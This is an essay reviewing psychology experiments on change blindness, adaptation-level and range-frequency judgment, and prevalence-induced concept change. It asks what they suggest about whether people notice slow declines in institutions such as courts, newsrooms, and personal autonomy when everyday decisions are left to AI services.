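A sudden change in part of a scene produces a visual transient, a brief local signal that draws attention to the spot. Researchers knew by the 1990s that people overlook large changes if something hides this signal, such as a blink, an eye movement or a blank screen lasting a tenth of a second. They mostly assumed that people would notice the change without such a disruption. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, tested this by making one photograph dissolve into another over 12 seconds. The photographs were identical except that an object had appeared, vanished or changed colour. Observers knew that something would change,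 watched the whole film and then clicked where they thought the change had happened.

When the change was gradual, observers located 64% of the objects that appeared or vanished, but only 31% of the colour changes. Other observers saw the first picture, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the second picture, and they found 41% of the colour changes. People therefore missed more colour changes when they could watch them happen than when a blank screen interrupted the view. The colours were easy to tell apart, since observers found 92% of the changes when the pictures swapped instantly with no blank screen. Vanishing objects may have been easier to spot because they turned transparent as they faded, which looks odd in a photograph.

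The size of the change hardly affected detection. Guessing affected the scores, because every film contained a change and observers had to click somewhere. Simons and colleagues showed another group only one picture from each pair and asked what was likely to change. That group picked the right spot for 20% of the colour changes. If observers of the slow films guessed equally well when they saw no change, they detected only about 14% of the colour changes, and their other correct answers were guesses. This correction is rough because the changes that were easier to guess were also easier to see.

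People can miss gradual changes even in faces, which they watch closely. In *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions*, David, Laloyaux and colleagues (2006) photographed scenes with three actors and made one actor's face shift over 12 seconds between a neutral and an emotional expression. Twenty students looked for gradual changes and pressed a key when they found one. They also said whether they had seen the change, felt it or guessed, and the researchers discarded the guesses. The students detected about 15% of the changes in expression. Across these and the colour changes the study also tested, a blank screen between the two pictures made detection about three times as likely, and the detection rate for sudden changes was 81 to 85%.

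The 15% rate applies to a single film. If each film gave an independent 15% chance of noticing a change, about half the students would have noticed at least one of their four changes in expression. In *Undetected changes in visible stimuli influence subsequent decisions*, Laloyaux, Devue and colleagues (2007) did not warn people about changes and only asked them to memorise the faces. Fourteen of 49 students noticed something during the four changing films they saw.

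The largest of these studies is Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*. In their cartoon scenes, a large central area such as a car or a floor changed colour over 16 seconds, while one to three smaller things each changed within a second. All 923 participants knew to look for changes and described afterwards what they had seen. Only 12% noticed the slow change. They reported 44% of the quick changes, so most were evidently paying some attention.

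| Study | What changed | Slow change noticed | With a blank screen | Sudden or quick change noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simons and colleagues | An object appeared or vanished | 64% | 57% | 97% |
| Simons and colleagues | Colour of an object or region | 31% | 41% | 92% |
| David and colleagues | Facial expression | 15% | About three times as often | 84% |
| Frey and colleagues | Colour of a large central area | 12% | Not tested | 60 to 80%, in selected scenes |

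In the cartoon study, detection depended heavily on the colours. Almost nobody noticed yellow turning to orange, but about a quarter noticed blue turning to yellow. When the area changed from purple to orange, it looked pink for a few moments, and people who reported the change often mentioned the pink. Passing through a colour with its own name may make a change easier to notice, although changes between distant colours were also faster. Frey and colleagues recorded detection rates below 1% in a later experiment, but they had chosen films in which nobody had noticed the change the first time, so those rates are weak evidence about slow changes in general.

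The instructions gave observers every reason to report a change they noticed, and in the photograph experiments they had to click somewhere even if they were unsure. But most of these studies had no films without a change, so they cannot give a proper estimate of *d*′. Observers may also have sensed something and dismissed it, and Laloyaux and colleagues favour an account of this kind. Eye and head movements constantly shift the image on the retina, so a visual system that treated every small discrepancy as an event in the world would produce endless false alarms. On this account, the visual system therefore ignores discrepancies below a threshold, and a slow change consists entirely of such discrepancies. The criterion is applied within the visual system, at a lower level than people's decisions about what to report.

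### Looking harder, and comparing the beginning with the end

Telling people to look for a change helps surprisingly little, since nearly all the observers in these experiments were already looking for one, but telling them where to look should help much more. Simons and colleagues note that the changes were visible to anyone attending to the right object, and they attribute the misses to attention rather than eyesight. They also suspect that observers wrongly expected any visible change to catch their eye, so they waited for that to happen and did not bother to memorise the scene.

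One participant in a pilot study decided on her own to study the picture at the start, close her eyes, and open them again at the end. She could no longer see the change happen, so her task became comparing two pictures. *Change Detection* (Rensink, 2002) distinguishes change from both motion and difference. A slow dissolve has no visible motion, and the earlier picture is no longer there to compare with the present one, so viewers have to rely on memory.

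A change is obvious when the last view directly follows the first, as with the instant swaps (92 and 97%). Hollingworth and Henderson (2004) showed this more strikingly in *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, where they rotated a scene one degree at a time, with a brief blank between views. According to Laloyaux and colleagues, half the participants remained unaware of the rotation up to 48 degrees. But when the scene jumped back to its original position after an unnoticed rotation of 20 or 30 degrees, most people clearly saw it move. Their memory of the scene had followed the rotation, so the original view now looked like a change.

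### What remains of the earlier picture

People could detect a slow change by consulting a good memory of how things looked earlier, but not if that memory had been completely updated to match the present. In *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which is closer to the truth. They showed participants a 20-second film in which a colour changed slowly, then covered the picture, drew attention to the area that had changed and showed it again in some colour. Participants said whether it matched what they had seen just before the cover appeared.

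The cover was either plain grey, which leaves very short-lived visual memories intact, or a busy cartoon, which erases them. After the grey cover, people accepted the final colour more often than the initial one, so they briefly had a fairly precise memory of the recent past. After the cartoon, they accepted the initial, middle and final colours about equally often, but usually rejected a colour from the other side of the colour wheel. They remembered that the car was yellowish but could not say which yellow. In another experiment, the colour never changed, but people whose short-lived memory had been erased still accepted a neighbouring colour that had never appeared.

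On this evidence, Frey and colleagues suggest that people might miss the change even if they tried to compare the two memories, because the precise one fades too soon and the lasting one is too coarse. They predict that people should notice a slow change between colours that the coarse memory can tell apart. Their earlier experiment with 923 people comes close to testing this. It included changes from purple to orange and from blue to yellow, which are far apart on the colour wheel. More people noticed these changes, but at least three-quarters still missed them. This suggests that people failed to compare, at least for large changes. They probably remembered that the car used to be blue but did not ask themselves whether it still was.

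In the second of the memory experiments, the matching task pointed participants to the area that had changed, yet 96.6% were still classed as blind to the slow change when the researchers asked about changes immediately afterwards. None of the 308 people who watched films without a slow colour change reported one. False alarms about colour were very rare in this task, as one would expect if people were cautious about reporting changes as well as insensitive to them.

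Changes that people don't notice can still affect their behaviour. In the face study by Laloyaux and colleagues, the 35 students who had noticed nothing were less confident in their choice of face after a changing film than after a still one, and tended to choose an expression from late in the change. The researchers concede that these students may simply have guessed more often and remembered the end best. Berberian, Chambaron and Cleeremans (2012), in *Action blindness in response to gradual changes*, also found that people can adjust their behaviour to a gradual change without being aware of it.

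### Seeing the present as more like the past

All these explanations assume that people see the present correctly but fail to notice how it differs from the past. In *Illusion of visual stability through active perceptual serial dependence*, Manassi and Whitney (2022) argue that people can misperceive the present because of serial dependence, the tendency to judge what is in view as more like what came just before than it really is.

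In one experiment, people watched a 30-second film of a face that aged smoothly from young to old. They then saw a still picture identical to the last frame and were asked how old that face was. Their average answer was 20.2 years, compared with 25.5 among people who saw only the still picture. When the film ran backwards and ended on the young face, viewers said 18.4 instead of 13. Each participant gave a single answer and did not know beforehand what the question would be.

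Several further experiments make it unlikely that people were just giving safe, middling answers. A middle-aged version of the face was rated 20.5 on its own, 19.1 after a film that started young, and 22.1 after one that started old. This shift toward the film's starting point was weaker when the face aged in a few jumps instead of smoothly, and it persisted when 15 seconds passed between the film and the picture. Ratings shifted 28% of the way back to the starting point when the picture was clear, and 48% when visual noise increasingly obscured the face during the film, as in the main experiment. If something similar happens with institutions, it should be strongest where the evidence is unclear, but that is a guess based on experiments with faces.

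Manassi and Whitney conclude that the illusion arises in perception, but acknowledge that other researchers attribute serial dependence to decisions or memory. A single rating given after the film cannot fully settle this. They also did not ask viewers whether the face had changed, and a viewer could notice it ageing and still underestimate its final age. The experiments show a lag in judgment, which would make a gradual decline look milder than it is without necessarily hiding it. Adaptation to a face normally has the opposite effect and makes the next face look less like it, so what people have recently seen can make a loss seem either smaller or larger.

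### From seconds to years

The films in these experiments lasted between 12 and 30 seconds, and what viewers had seen earlier measurably influenced their ratings for perhaps 15 seconds. If a country's courts weaken over ten years, a visual memory that fades within seconds cannot explain why people fail to notice. A court, as an institution, also has no retinal image for the visual system to stabilise.

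The laboratory also removes most of what people use to detect slow changes elsewhere. Observers watched alone, could not go back to the first picture and had nothing at stake, whereas a town has archives and people with a motive to search them. An event such as the dismissal of a judge might also draw attention to the right place, somewhat as a visual transient does. Such events might equally distract people from slower changes, but the quick changes in the cartoon films did not seem to do this, since observers missed 97.7% of the slow changes even in films without quick ones.

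Simons and colleagues mention a more basic difference when they point out that nobody sees grass or hair grow. Such changes are too slow to produce a transient, a signal of change that a person could perceive, yet people notice afterwards that the lawn needs cutting. No gradual change over months or years produces a transient, and people still notice many of them, so the lack of a transient cannot explain why they miss a particular one. People notice long grass because they know how a lawn ought to look, and whether they notice a weakened court probably depends on whether they have kept a similar standard for courts.

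## Rating experiments: how past experience sets the standard

Few things come with a clear standard, so people form one from past experience. Psychologists use rating experiments to study how they do this. Participants lift a series of weights or read a list of salaries, and rate each item with a word such as "heavy" or a number from 1 to 7. The experimenter then changes some of the items and checks whether people rate the unchanged ones differently.

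### Helson's adaptation level

The American psychologist Harry Helson began with colour vision. In the 1930s he lit grey samples of varying lightness with strongly coloured light. Under red light the palest samples looked red, the darkest looked blue-green, and some in between still looked grey. In *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*, Edwards (2018) traces how Helson developed this neutral point, the "adaptation reflectance", into a general theory of judgment that economists later took up.

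In the general theory, the neutral point is the adaptation level. People call a weight heavy if it lies above that level and light if it lies below. The level is an average of everything relevant that a person has met, and Helson sorted these stimuli into kinds. *Psychophysical Research and Map Reading Analysis* describes focal stimuli as the ones a person is attending to, background stimuli as the ones around them, and residual stimuli as what the person brings along from the past. For stimuli that follow Fechner's logarithmic law, Helson averaged the logarithms, which gives a weighted geometric mean:

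*A* = *F*^(*p*) · *B*^(*q*) · *R*^(*s*), with *p* + *q* + *s* = 1

Here *F*, *B* and *R* are the geometric means of the focal, background and residual stimuli, and the exponents set how much each one counts. Suppose a woman lifts a series of weights whose geometric mean is 200 grams, and the weights she has lifted in the past also average 200 grams. If she lifts an 800-gram weight before each one, and this background weight counts for a quarter of the average, her adaptation level rises from 200 to about 283 grams. She would now call a 250-gram weight light, though she would have called it heavy before.

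The residual part matters most in a slow decline, but it is also the hardest to determine. Experimenters seldom know what their participants have lifted before, so they tend to choose whatever residual value best fits the judgments, which makes the theory hard to refute.

In 1963 Rethlingshafer and Hinckley got around part of this problem by studying judgments of age, since everyone's own age is known. They asked people at what age an adult is neither young nor old. On average, children of about ten said 36, students said 41, and people in their seventies said 49 (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2023, *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*). Rethlingshafer and Hinckley reproduced these figures by averaging the participants' own ages with the ages they were judging.

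The standard did shift with experience, but by only 13 years over sixty-odd years of extra life. The study also compared different people at one time, so the older participants may always have thought that middle age begins late. Or they may not have wanted to call themselves old.

Adaptation is well established in vision research. Webster (2015), in *Visual Adaptation*, reviews evidence that people adapt to colour, blur, motion, the look of faces and even how open a scene seems. The lens of the eye yellows steadily with age, yet what looks white hardly changes. People go decades without noticing this slow change, and they are better off for it. After cataract surgery, patients' colour vision takes months to readjust.

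Adaptation has limits even in vision. Webster points out that some pairings of colour and form that people can plainly see produce no aftereffect, apparently because the visual system does not encode them in a way that can adapt. So the fact that people adapt to the yellowing lens does not imply that they adapt to weaker courts. Lockhead, in *Context Defines Psychology*, also mentions some effects of context that appear too quickly to come from adaptation.

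Recent stimuli can shift judgments in the opposite direction to the one Helson's theory predicts. In his theory, a dim light lowers the standard, so the next light should look brighter. But Lockhead (2004), in *Absolute Judgments Are Relative*, describes experiments in which people judged a light to be closer in brightness to the one just before it than it was, while lights shown earlier had the opposite effect. Manassi and Whitney found a similar bias towards the recent past in their experiments with ageing faces.

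### Has the sensation changed, or only the word?

S. S. Stevens objected in 1958 that Helson had confused a change in words with a change in sensation. Someone who talks about a large mouse and a small elephant knows which is bigger. "Large" means large for a mouse. Similarly, the woman who calls 250 grams light after lifting 800 may feel the same heaviness as before and just be fitting her words to a new series. In 1971 Stevens wrote that such effects "rate no better than a nuisance".

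Ratings can mislead in the way he described. Birnbaum had one group of people rate how big 9 is and another group rate 221, and 9 got the higher rating. People who rated both numbers did not make this mistake. Presumably 9 brings to mind single digits, among which it is large, and 221 brings to mind numbers in the hundreds, among which it is small. A survey in which one generation rates its courts and the next generation later rates its own has the same design.

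Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, tested Stevens's kind of explanation with squares containing between 12 and 90 dots. Everyone saw the same six patterns, plus five more that were either mostly sparse or mostly dense. When people rated how dark each pattern looked, the extra patterns made a large difference. The ratings of 12 and 18 dots were further apart than those of 60 and 90 when the extra patterns were mostly sparse, and closer together when they were mostly dense.

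Eighty other students compared the patterns directly and judged which pairs differed more. They ranked the pairs in about the same order in both contexts. If the sensations themselves had shifted, these judgments should have differed between contexts in the same way the ratings did. So the extra patterns had changed how people turned a sensation into a rating, not the sensation itself.

When people compared the darkness of a dot pattern with the size of a circle, however, the context did alter the underlying values. Mellers and Birnbaum suggest that people compare things of different kinds by judging where each stands among its own kind, as when they decide whether a punishment fits a crime. This result may matter more for autonomy than the first. Someone deciding whether a convenient AI service is worth some loss of control is also comparing things of different kinds. If their idea of a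 normal amount of control has fallen, their choice could change, as well as the words they use to describe how much control they have.

Other research also suggests that Stevens was only partly right. *Two Empirical Tests of Informal Predictions from Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory* concludes that context affects both perception and responses, so a theory with one mechanism is probably too simple. In *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?*, the spacing of a set of values biased how people later recalled them, which is hard to explain by the meaning of a rating scale. A similar dispute concerns anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just considered. One theory holds that the number distorts how people use the scale, but *Anchoring without scale distortion* found a robust effect that this theory could not easily explain.

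### Position in the range and position in the ranking

Helson reduced a person's whole experience to a single number. In the 1960s Allen Parducci argued that people use more of it than that. In his range-frequency theory, a judgment is a compromise between where an item lies between the lowest and highest values and how many of the other items it beats:

range value: *H*(*x*) = (*x* − min) / (max − min)

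frequency value: *F*(*x*) = (rank of *x* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

judgment: *J*(*x*) = *w* · *F*(*x*) + (1 − *w*) · *H*(*x*)

The lowest of the *n* items has rank 1, and *w* is the weight given to the ranking, typically about 0.5. The formula for *H* assumes that subjective value rises in proportion to *x*. Judgments range from 0, the bottom of the scale, to 1, the top.

In 2006, Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed a simpler theory, called decision by sampling. It holds that a person compares an item with others drawn from memory and from what is at hand, checking only whether it is better or worse than each, without needing to know by how much. The person's judgment of the item is its relative rank within that sample, *F*(*x*).

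The three theories can disagree about simple cases. Suppose a subscriber can think of five newspapers, with 8, 10, 12, 16 and 40 pages, and judges them by length. If all five count equally and nothing else counts, Helson's adaptation level is their geometric mean, about 14.4 pages.

| Pages | Helson: pages ÷ adaptation level (neutral = 1) | Decision by sampling (neutral = 0.5) | Range-frequency, *w* = 0.5 (neutral = 0.5) |
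|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.11 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 2.78 | 1 | 1 |

Decision by sampling predicts a neutral rating for the twelve-page paper, because it is longer than two of the other papers and shorter than two. The other theories predict a poor rating, because the forty-page paper raises the average and widens the range. Range-frequency theory puts the neutral point at sixteen pages, which is better than average under Helson's theory.

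If the subscriber forgets the forty-page paper, the adaptation level drops to 11.1 pages, so a twelve-page paper now seems slightly good. Its rating rises from 0.50 to 0.67 under decision by sampling, and from 0.31 to 0.58 under range-frequency theory. In all three theories, losing one memory can turn a poor or middling newspaper into a fairly good one, even though the newspaper hasn't changed.

According to Birnbaum and Rouvere, Parducci's theory leads to the odd advice that people should turn down a wonderful experience they can have only once, because it would stretch their range upwards and make everyday pleasures seem worse. The same effect helps somebody trying to notice a decline. A single vivid memory of something much better keeps the top of the range where it was, even after hundreds of mediocre examples.

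### Twenty-two salaries

Birnbaum and Rouvere tested these three theories and three others on satisfaction with pay. Their immediate target was ensemble theory, which Putnam-Farr and Morewedge proposed in 2021. In that theory, people who earn more than the average compare their pay with the average and the top salary, people who earn less compare theirs with the average and the bottom salary, and rank has no effect on satisfaction.

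In the first experiment, 325 people recruited through Reddit and Twitter imagined finding a list of what 22 equally qualified colleagues earned for the same work. They rated how happy they would be with each salary. Two versions of the list ran from $40,000 to $52,000 and shared seven salaries, but the other salaries were clustered in different parts of that range. A salary of $46,000 was ninth from the bottom in the first list and fourteenth in the second.

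People liked $46,000 better in the second list, even though the average salary there was slightly higher, at $46,400 against $45,700. If they had been comparing it with the average, they should have liked it no better. They preferred $42,000 and $50,000 in the first list, where those two salaries ranked higher. On a graph of satisfaction against salary, the lines for the two lists crossed near $44,000 and again near $48,000. Range-frequency theory and decision by sampling both predict this double crossover, but no theory that considers only the average, the spread and the endpoints does.

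The second experiment separated those two. Most of its 607 participants were students at a Californian university. Each list contained the same 13 salaries between $42,000 and $50,000, always at the same ranks, but the lowest salary in the list was either $26,000 or $40,000 and the highest either $52,000 or $70,000. If only rank mattered, the 13 salaries should have received the same ratings in every list. Instead, their ratings were highest in the list from $26,000 to $52,000 and lowest in the list from $40,000 to $70,000. Raising the top salary lowered satisfaction even with salaries below the average, which ensemble theory rules out.

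| Theory | What a salary's rating depends on | Predicts the double crossover? | Predicts the effect of the endpoints? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation level | Weighted average | No | No, the lines should stay parallel |
| Correlation–regression | Average and spread | No | Roughly |
| Inferred distribution | Rank in a bell curve imagined from the average and endpoints | No | Roughly |
| Ensemble | Average and the endpoint on the same side of it | No | Partly |
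| Decision by sampling | Rank in a sample | Yes | No, in its original form |
| Range-frequency | Rank and position in the range | Yes | Yes |

The evidence for range-frequency theory is good, but less clear-cut than the table makes it look. Birnbaum and Rouvere left 104 of the 325 participants out of the main analysis of the first experiment because their answers followed unusual patterns. Of these, 64 had seen the first list and 40 had seen the second, an imbalance that weakens the comparison between randomly assigned groups. The results do agree with earlier work on judging numbers, and the second experiment lost a smaller share of its participants. But all participants had the whole list on a screen, unlike someone judging a newspaper against twenty years of memories.

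The excluded answers are interesting in themselves. Thirty-four people gave every salary the lowest rating and 14 gave every salary the highest. Some in the first group commented that nobody could live on so little, and some in the second that the amounts were unbelievably high. They had brought their own standards, and a list of 22 salaries did nothing to shift them. (Others objected to unequal pay as such, so not every flat row of answers reflects a strong prior standard.)

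Among the 191 participants who worked full time, those earning more than $52,000 were also less satisfied with the listed salaries than those earning less. Birnbaum and Rouvere used range-frequency theory to estimate the range of salaries that different income groups had in mind. It ran from about $27,000 to $58,000 for people earning less than $40,000, and from about $39,000 to $69,000 for those earning $85,000 or more. These endpoints are rough because they depend on an assumed shape for the distribution.

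The experiments support Helson's basic idea that people judge things against what they have met before, but the average in his formula is too crude a summary of that experience. An average is still useful for working out what happens when a standard moves over time, because the arithmetic is simple.

### A slow decline, worked through

Helson's theory says what the standard is at a given moment and does not say how quickly it moves. A simple assumption, which is not his own, is that each year the standard closes a fixed fraction *a* of its distance from the present:

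AL(*t*) = AL(*t* − 1) + *a* · [*x*(*t*) − AL(*t* − 1)]

Here *x*(*t*) is the quality of, say, a country's courts in year *t*, and AL(*t*) is a citizen's standard after that year. Suppose both start at 100 and quality then changes by *r* points a year. The citizen compares each year's courts with the standard carried over from the year before. In the first year the gap is *r*. After that, a share 1 − *a* of the old gap survives and another *r* joins it, so the gap in year *t* is

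*r* + (1 − *a*)*r* + … + (1 − *a*)^(*t*−1) · *r* = *r* · [1 − (1 − *a*)^*t*] / *a*

As the years pass, the term (1 − *a*)^*t* shrinks towards zero and the gap levels off at *r*/*a*, where the standard falls as fast as the courts get worse.

Suppose the courts get worse by one point a year, and a citizen notices only a gap of at least 5 points. This example treats the just-noticeable difference as a sharp threshold.

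| Share of the distance closed each year | Gap in year 1 | Year 5 | Year 7 | Year 20 | Final gap | When the citizen notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Never |
| *a* = 0.25 | 1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4 | Never |
| *a* = 0.1 | 1 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 8.8 | 10 | Year 7 |
| *a* close to 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 20 | No practical limit | Year 5 |

With *a* = 1, the citizen compares the courts only with how they were last year, as Luce's coffee drinker compares each cup with the one before. With *a* close to 0, the standard hardly moves, so the citizen keeps comparing the courts with how they were at the start. If *a* = 0.25 and the courts lose one point a year for 30 years, the gap between the courts and the citizen's standard stays below 4 points. The citizen can't notice a gap smaller than 5 points, so the 30-point decline goes unnoticed.

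People keep missing a decline only if they have both a detection threshold and a standard that adapts quickly. A citizen with a fixed standard has the same threshold as the others but notices in year five. Someone who could detect a one-point gap would notice in the first year, whatever the value of *a*. In this example, people keep missing the decline only if *a* is at least 0.2, which means that roughly half of their standard comes from the latest three years, a short memory for an adult who has lived in the same country for decades.

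The speed of the decline matters just as much. If the courts lose two points a year, the citizen with *a* = 0.25 notices in year four. Pauses also help hide a decline. After six years of losing a point a year, the gap for someone with *a* = 0.1 is 4.7. If the decline then stops for five years, the gap shrinks to 2.8, and the courts can get worse for three more years before that person notices. The model is symmetrical, so slow improvements go unnoticed too, and nothing in it implies that people are worse at noticing losses than gains.

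When something shrinks by a constant percentage, the calculation uses logarithms, as Helson's own formula does. The number of local journalists in America, for example, has fallen by just under 7% a year since 2002. For a reader with *a* = 0.25, a newsroom would by now be about a quarter smaller than the one they think of as normal. With *a* = 0.1, it would be about half the size they think of as normal. Most people could presumably detect a difference of a quarter if they were looking at the reporters, but readers see the newspaper, not its staff.

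Laboratory data are a poor guide to how fast standards change in real life. In Lockhead's examples the last few trials have a large effect, but each trial lasts only seconds and the lights mean nothing to the people judging them. It may also be wrong to assume a single value of *a*. Webster describes experiments in which people adapted for a long time to one stimulus, such as a clockwise tilt, and then briefly to its opposite. The brief exposure cancelled the first aftereffect, but that aftereffect returned as the effect of the brief exposure wore off, so at least two processes must have been working at different speeds. If standards for institutions work like this, a citizen could judge the day's news against a recent standard and still have an older one that the right reminder would bring back.

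### What people compare their institutions with

Birnbaum and Rouvere suggest that people's standards for pay draw on their own income, what their friends and relatives earn, and what they learn from the media. Their standards for courts and parliaments must draw on a different mix of sources, and on much less information.

People have much more personal experience of pay than of courts. Someone who has been to court only once, over a parking fine in 1998, may have a badly outdated standard for courts, but no newer case has changed it. People who deal with a public office every month have plenty of recent experience of it, and in the model above, recent experience pulls a standard down.

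A better-governed neighbour can keep the top of the range high even if a country's own past has faded from memory, as long as the neighbour is not declining too. Comparison with badly governed countries, however, makes people rate their own more highly. In the newspaper example, adding a two-page leaflet to the five papers raises the twelve-page paper's rating from 0.31 to 0.43 under range-frequency theory. Adding lower salaries had the same effect in the salary experiment. A government might therefore make its citizens more content with weak courts if it keeps talking about dictatorships.

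Written history can keep a standard from shifting, because an account of how a court behaved forty years ago does not fade as memories do. But the account helps only if people know it and think of it at the right moment, and it can make the past look better than it was. People who judge their country against a golden age that never existed will complain of decline even if the country is doing no worse than before.

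Most of the remaining examples come from the news, and journalists choose them because they are unusual. A reader who sees mostly reports of coups abroad may rank the courts at home quite highly, while one who sees mostly domestic scandals may rank the same courts near the bottom. Neither reader can learn much about the average case from these reports.

A further difficulty arises if everyone hands control over everyday decisions to AI systems at about the same time. A person who wonders whether they leave too much to an assistant will probably compare themselves with friends and colleagues, who may all have made the same change. The people with more control would then be in the past, or in places that have not adopted the technology.

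Researchers could find out what people compare institutions with by adapting a method that Birnbaum and Rouvere propose for salaries. Their method asks people which salaries deserve each rating from 1 to 7, and then what share of all salaries falls into each category. A survey about courts could ask respondents to describe the best and worst courts they can think of before rating their own. If one person's best example dates from 1985 and another's from last year, the researcher would at least know that their ratings do not mean the same thing.

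## Categorisation experiments: when clear cases become rare or common

In public life, people often have to make a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a payment was a bribe or a minister's phone call to a judge was interference, rather than rate how bad something is. The boundary of such a category can move with experience, as the neutral point on a rating scale can. One form of this is prevalence-induced concept change, in which a category widens when its clear cases become rare and narrows when they become common.

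### Dots, faces and research proposals

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, introduced the term with seven experiments on Harvard students. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, each for half a second, and pressed a key to say whether the dot was blue. The colours ran in a hundred steps from very purple to very blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end throughout, while for the rest that share held for 200 trials, fell in steps over the next 150, and then stayed at 6%.

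Students in the stable group judged a given colour the same way at the end as at the beginning. Those who saw fewer and fewer blue dots started to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, mainly when the colour was ambiguous and in the middle of the range.

The later experiments varied the conditions and then the material, each time with a comparison group for whom the shares stayed constant.

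| Study | Students | Judgments each | Material | Share of clear cases | Special feature | Effect on the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1,000 | Dots: blue or not | 50% to 6% | None | Widened |
| 2 | 39 | 1,000 | Dots | 50% to 6% | Warning that blue dots would become rarer | Widened |
| 3 | 91 | 800 | Dots | 50% to 6% | Request to be consistent, with or without a cash prize | Widened, but less with the prize |
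| 4 | 37 | 800 | Dots | 50% to 6% | Sudden drop for some students | Widened equally after sudden and gradual drops |
| 5 | 22 | 1,000 | Dots | 6% to 50% | Blue dots became common | Narrowed |
| 6 | 48 | 800 | Faces: a threat or not | 50% to 6% | None | Widened |
| 7 | 84 | 240 | Research proposals: approve or reject | 33% to 4% | None | Widened |

In the seventh experiment, the students played members of an ethics board. One harmless proposal asked volunteers to list the cities they would most like to visit. An ambiguous one gave volunteers a plant that supposedly relieves itching but actually causes it. As plainly unethical proposals became rare, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

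The effect was hard to suppress. Levari and colleagues measured it with a coefficient for how much the link between a dot's colour and the answer "blue" changed during the session, compared with the stable group. In the third experiment, the coefficient was 22.0 for students given no instructions and 27.8 for those asked to be consistent, so the request alone did not help. When the researchers also promised $10 to each of the five most consistent participants, the coefficient was 15.3, about 30% lower than with no instructions.

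A moving boundary is a mistake for some categories but not for others. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a radiologist should not start seeing tumours in healthy tissue because real tumours have become rare.

All but one of these experiments concern unnoticed improvement rather than unnoticed decline. As a problem becomes rarer, people count more things as examples of it and may miss the improvement. Levari and colleagues suggest that this could be one reason most people think the world is getting worse. An ombudsman who had ended serious abuses might come to treat minor ones as serious and conclude that little had changed.

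The sudden drop in the fourth experiment changed people's answers as much as the gradual one did, at least by the last 200 trials, when both groups had seen few blue dots for some time. So even if this mechanism hides some declines, it doesn't explain why slow ones would be harder to notice than fast ones.

### When clear cases become common

In a society whose institutions are getting worse, clear abuses become more common. The fifth experiment comes closest to this situation because it raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%. Students became less likely to call the middling dots blue, with a coefficient of −8.1, compared with 12.5 in the first experiment. Narrowing may therefore be weaker than widening, but with about twenty students in each experiment, the difference could easily be due to chance. Levari and colleagues ran this reversed condition only with dots, not with threatening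 faces or unethical proposals.

Devine, Germain and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in the Prevalence of Thin Bodies Bias Young Women's Judgments*, showed 419 women aged 18 to 28 a series of 800 computer-generated female bodies and asked whether each was overweight. For about half the women, the share of thin bodies rose from 50% to 94%. In this group, "overweight" answers for a body with a body mass index of 23.35, well within the normal range, rose from 11% to 25%. They rose only from 8% to 9% among women for whom the share of thin bodies stayed at 50%.

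When thin bodies became common, women counted fewer bodies as thin. By the same logic, people who see many flagrant abuses should count fewer doubtful cases as abuses. But the study does not separately test what happens when clear cases become common, because with only two categories, making thin bodies common also makes overweight ones rare. It therefore largely repeats Levari's main design with new pictures.

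The women did not apply the new standard to themselves. Before and after the task, each chose the figure most like her own body and said whether it was overweight, and the growing share of thin bodies did not significantly change her judgment. Perhaps people could similarly grow more tolerant of how officials treat strangers but still object to being treated that way themselves.

In 2024 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, repeated the body study with 201 women and did not find the effect. The coefficient was 0.53, against 3.85 in the original, and was not statistically significant. The organisation attributes the result to the design and does not consider it strong evidence against the effect. Devine and colleagues had classed every body with a BMI above about 20 as overweight, but the bodies people disagreed about had BMIs between 23 and 32.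 The most informative pictures were therefore in the group that became rare. During the last 200 trials, the women who saw mostly thin bodies saw the one with a BMI of 23.35 only 80 times in total, so the 25% figure represents 20 answers.

### Why searchers miss what is rare

Research on visual search seems to contradict Levari's results. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for guns and knives in simulated X-rays of luggage. When the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, people missed a much larger share of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Searchers raise their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before they report something, and they give up sooner. The effect matters in medicine because the target can be rare. *How one block of trials influences the next* gives the example of a breast screening programme, where cancer may be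 present on only 0.5% of the images.

When targets become rare, people in search experiments report fewer doubtful cases, whereas Levari's students reported more. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suspected in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that feedback explained the difference. Searchers usually learn after each answer whether they were right, but Levari's students never did.

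Lyu and colleagues had people judge 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. Among the 51 people analysed, feedback reversed the effect. After the drop, they called more dots blue without feedback and fewer with it. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed.

Lyu and colleagues' explanation depends on what people can keep track of. Suppose someone misjudges one dot in five, whatever its colour. When 50 of 100 dots are blue, they wrongly reject ten blue dots and wrongly accept ten purple ones. When only ten are blue, they wrongly reject two and wrongly accept 18. With feedback, they learn that nearly all their mistakes are false alarms, so they become stricter. Without it, they notice only that they are pressing the "blue" key less often. They may infer from this that they have become too strict,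 and so become less strict.

A second experiment, with 48 participants, used shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, and feedback again made people stricter. Participants who started without feedback widened their category when rounded shapes became rare, but those who had already done the task with feedback did not, as though they had kept the stricter standard.

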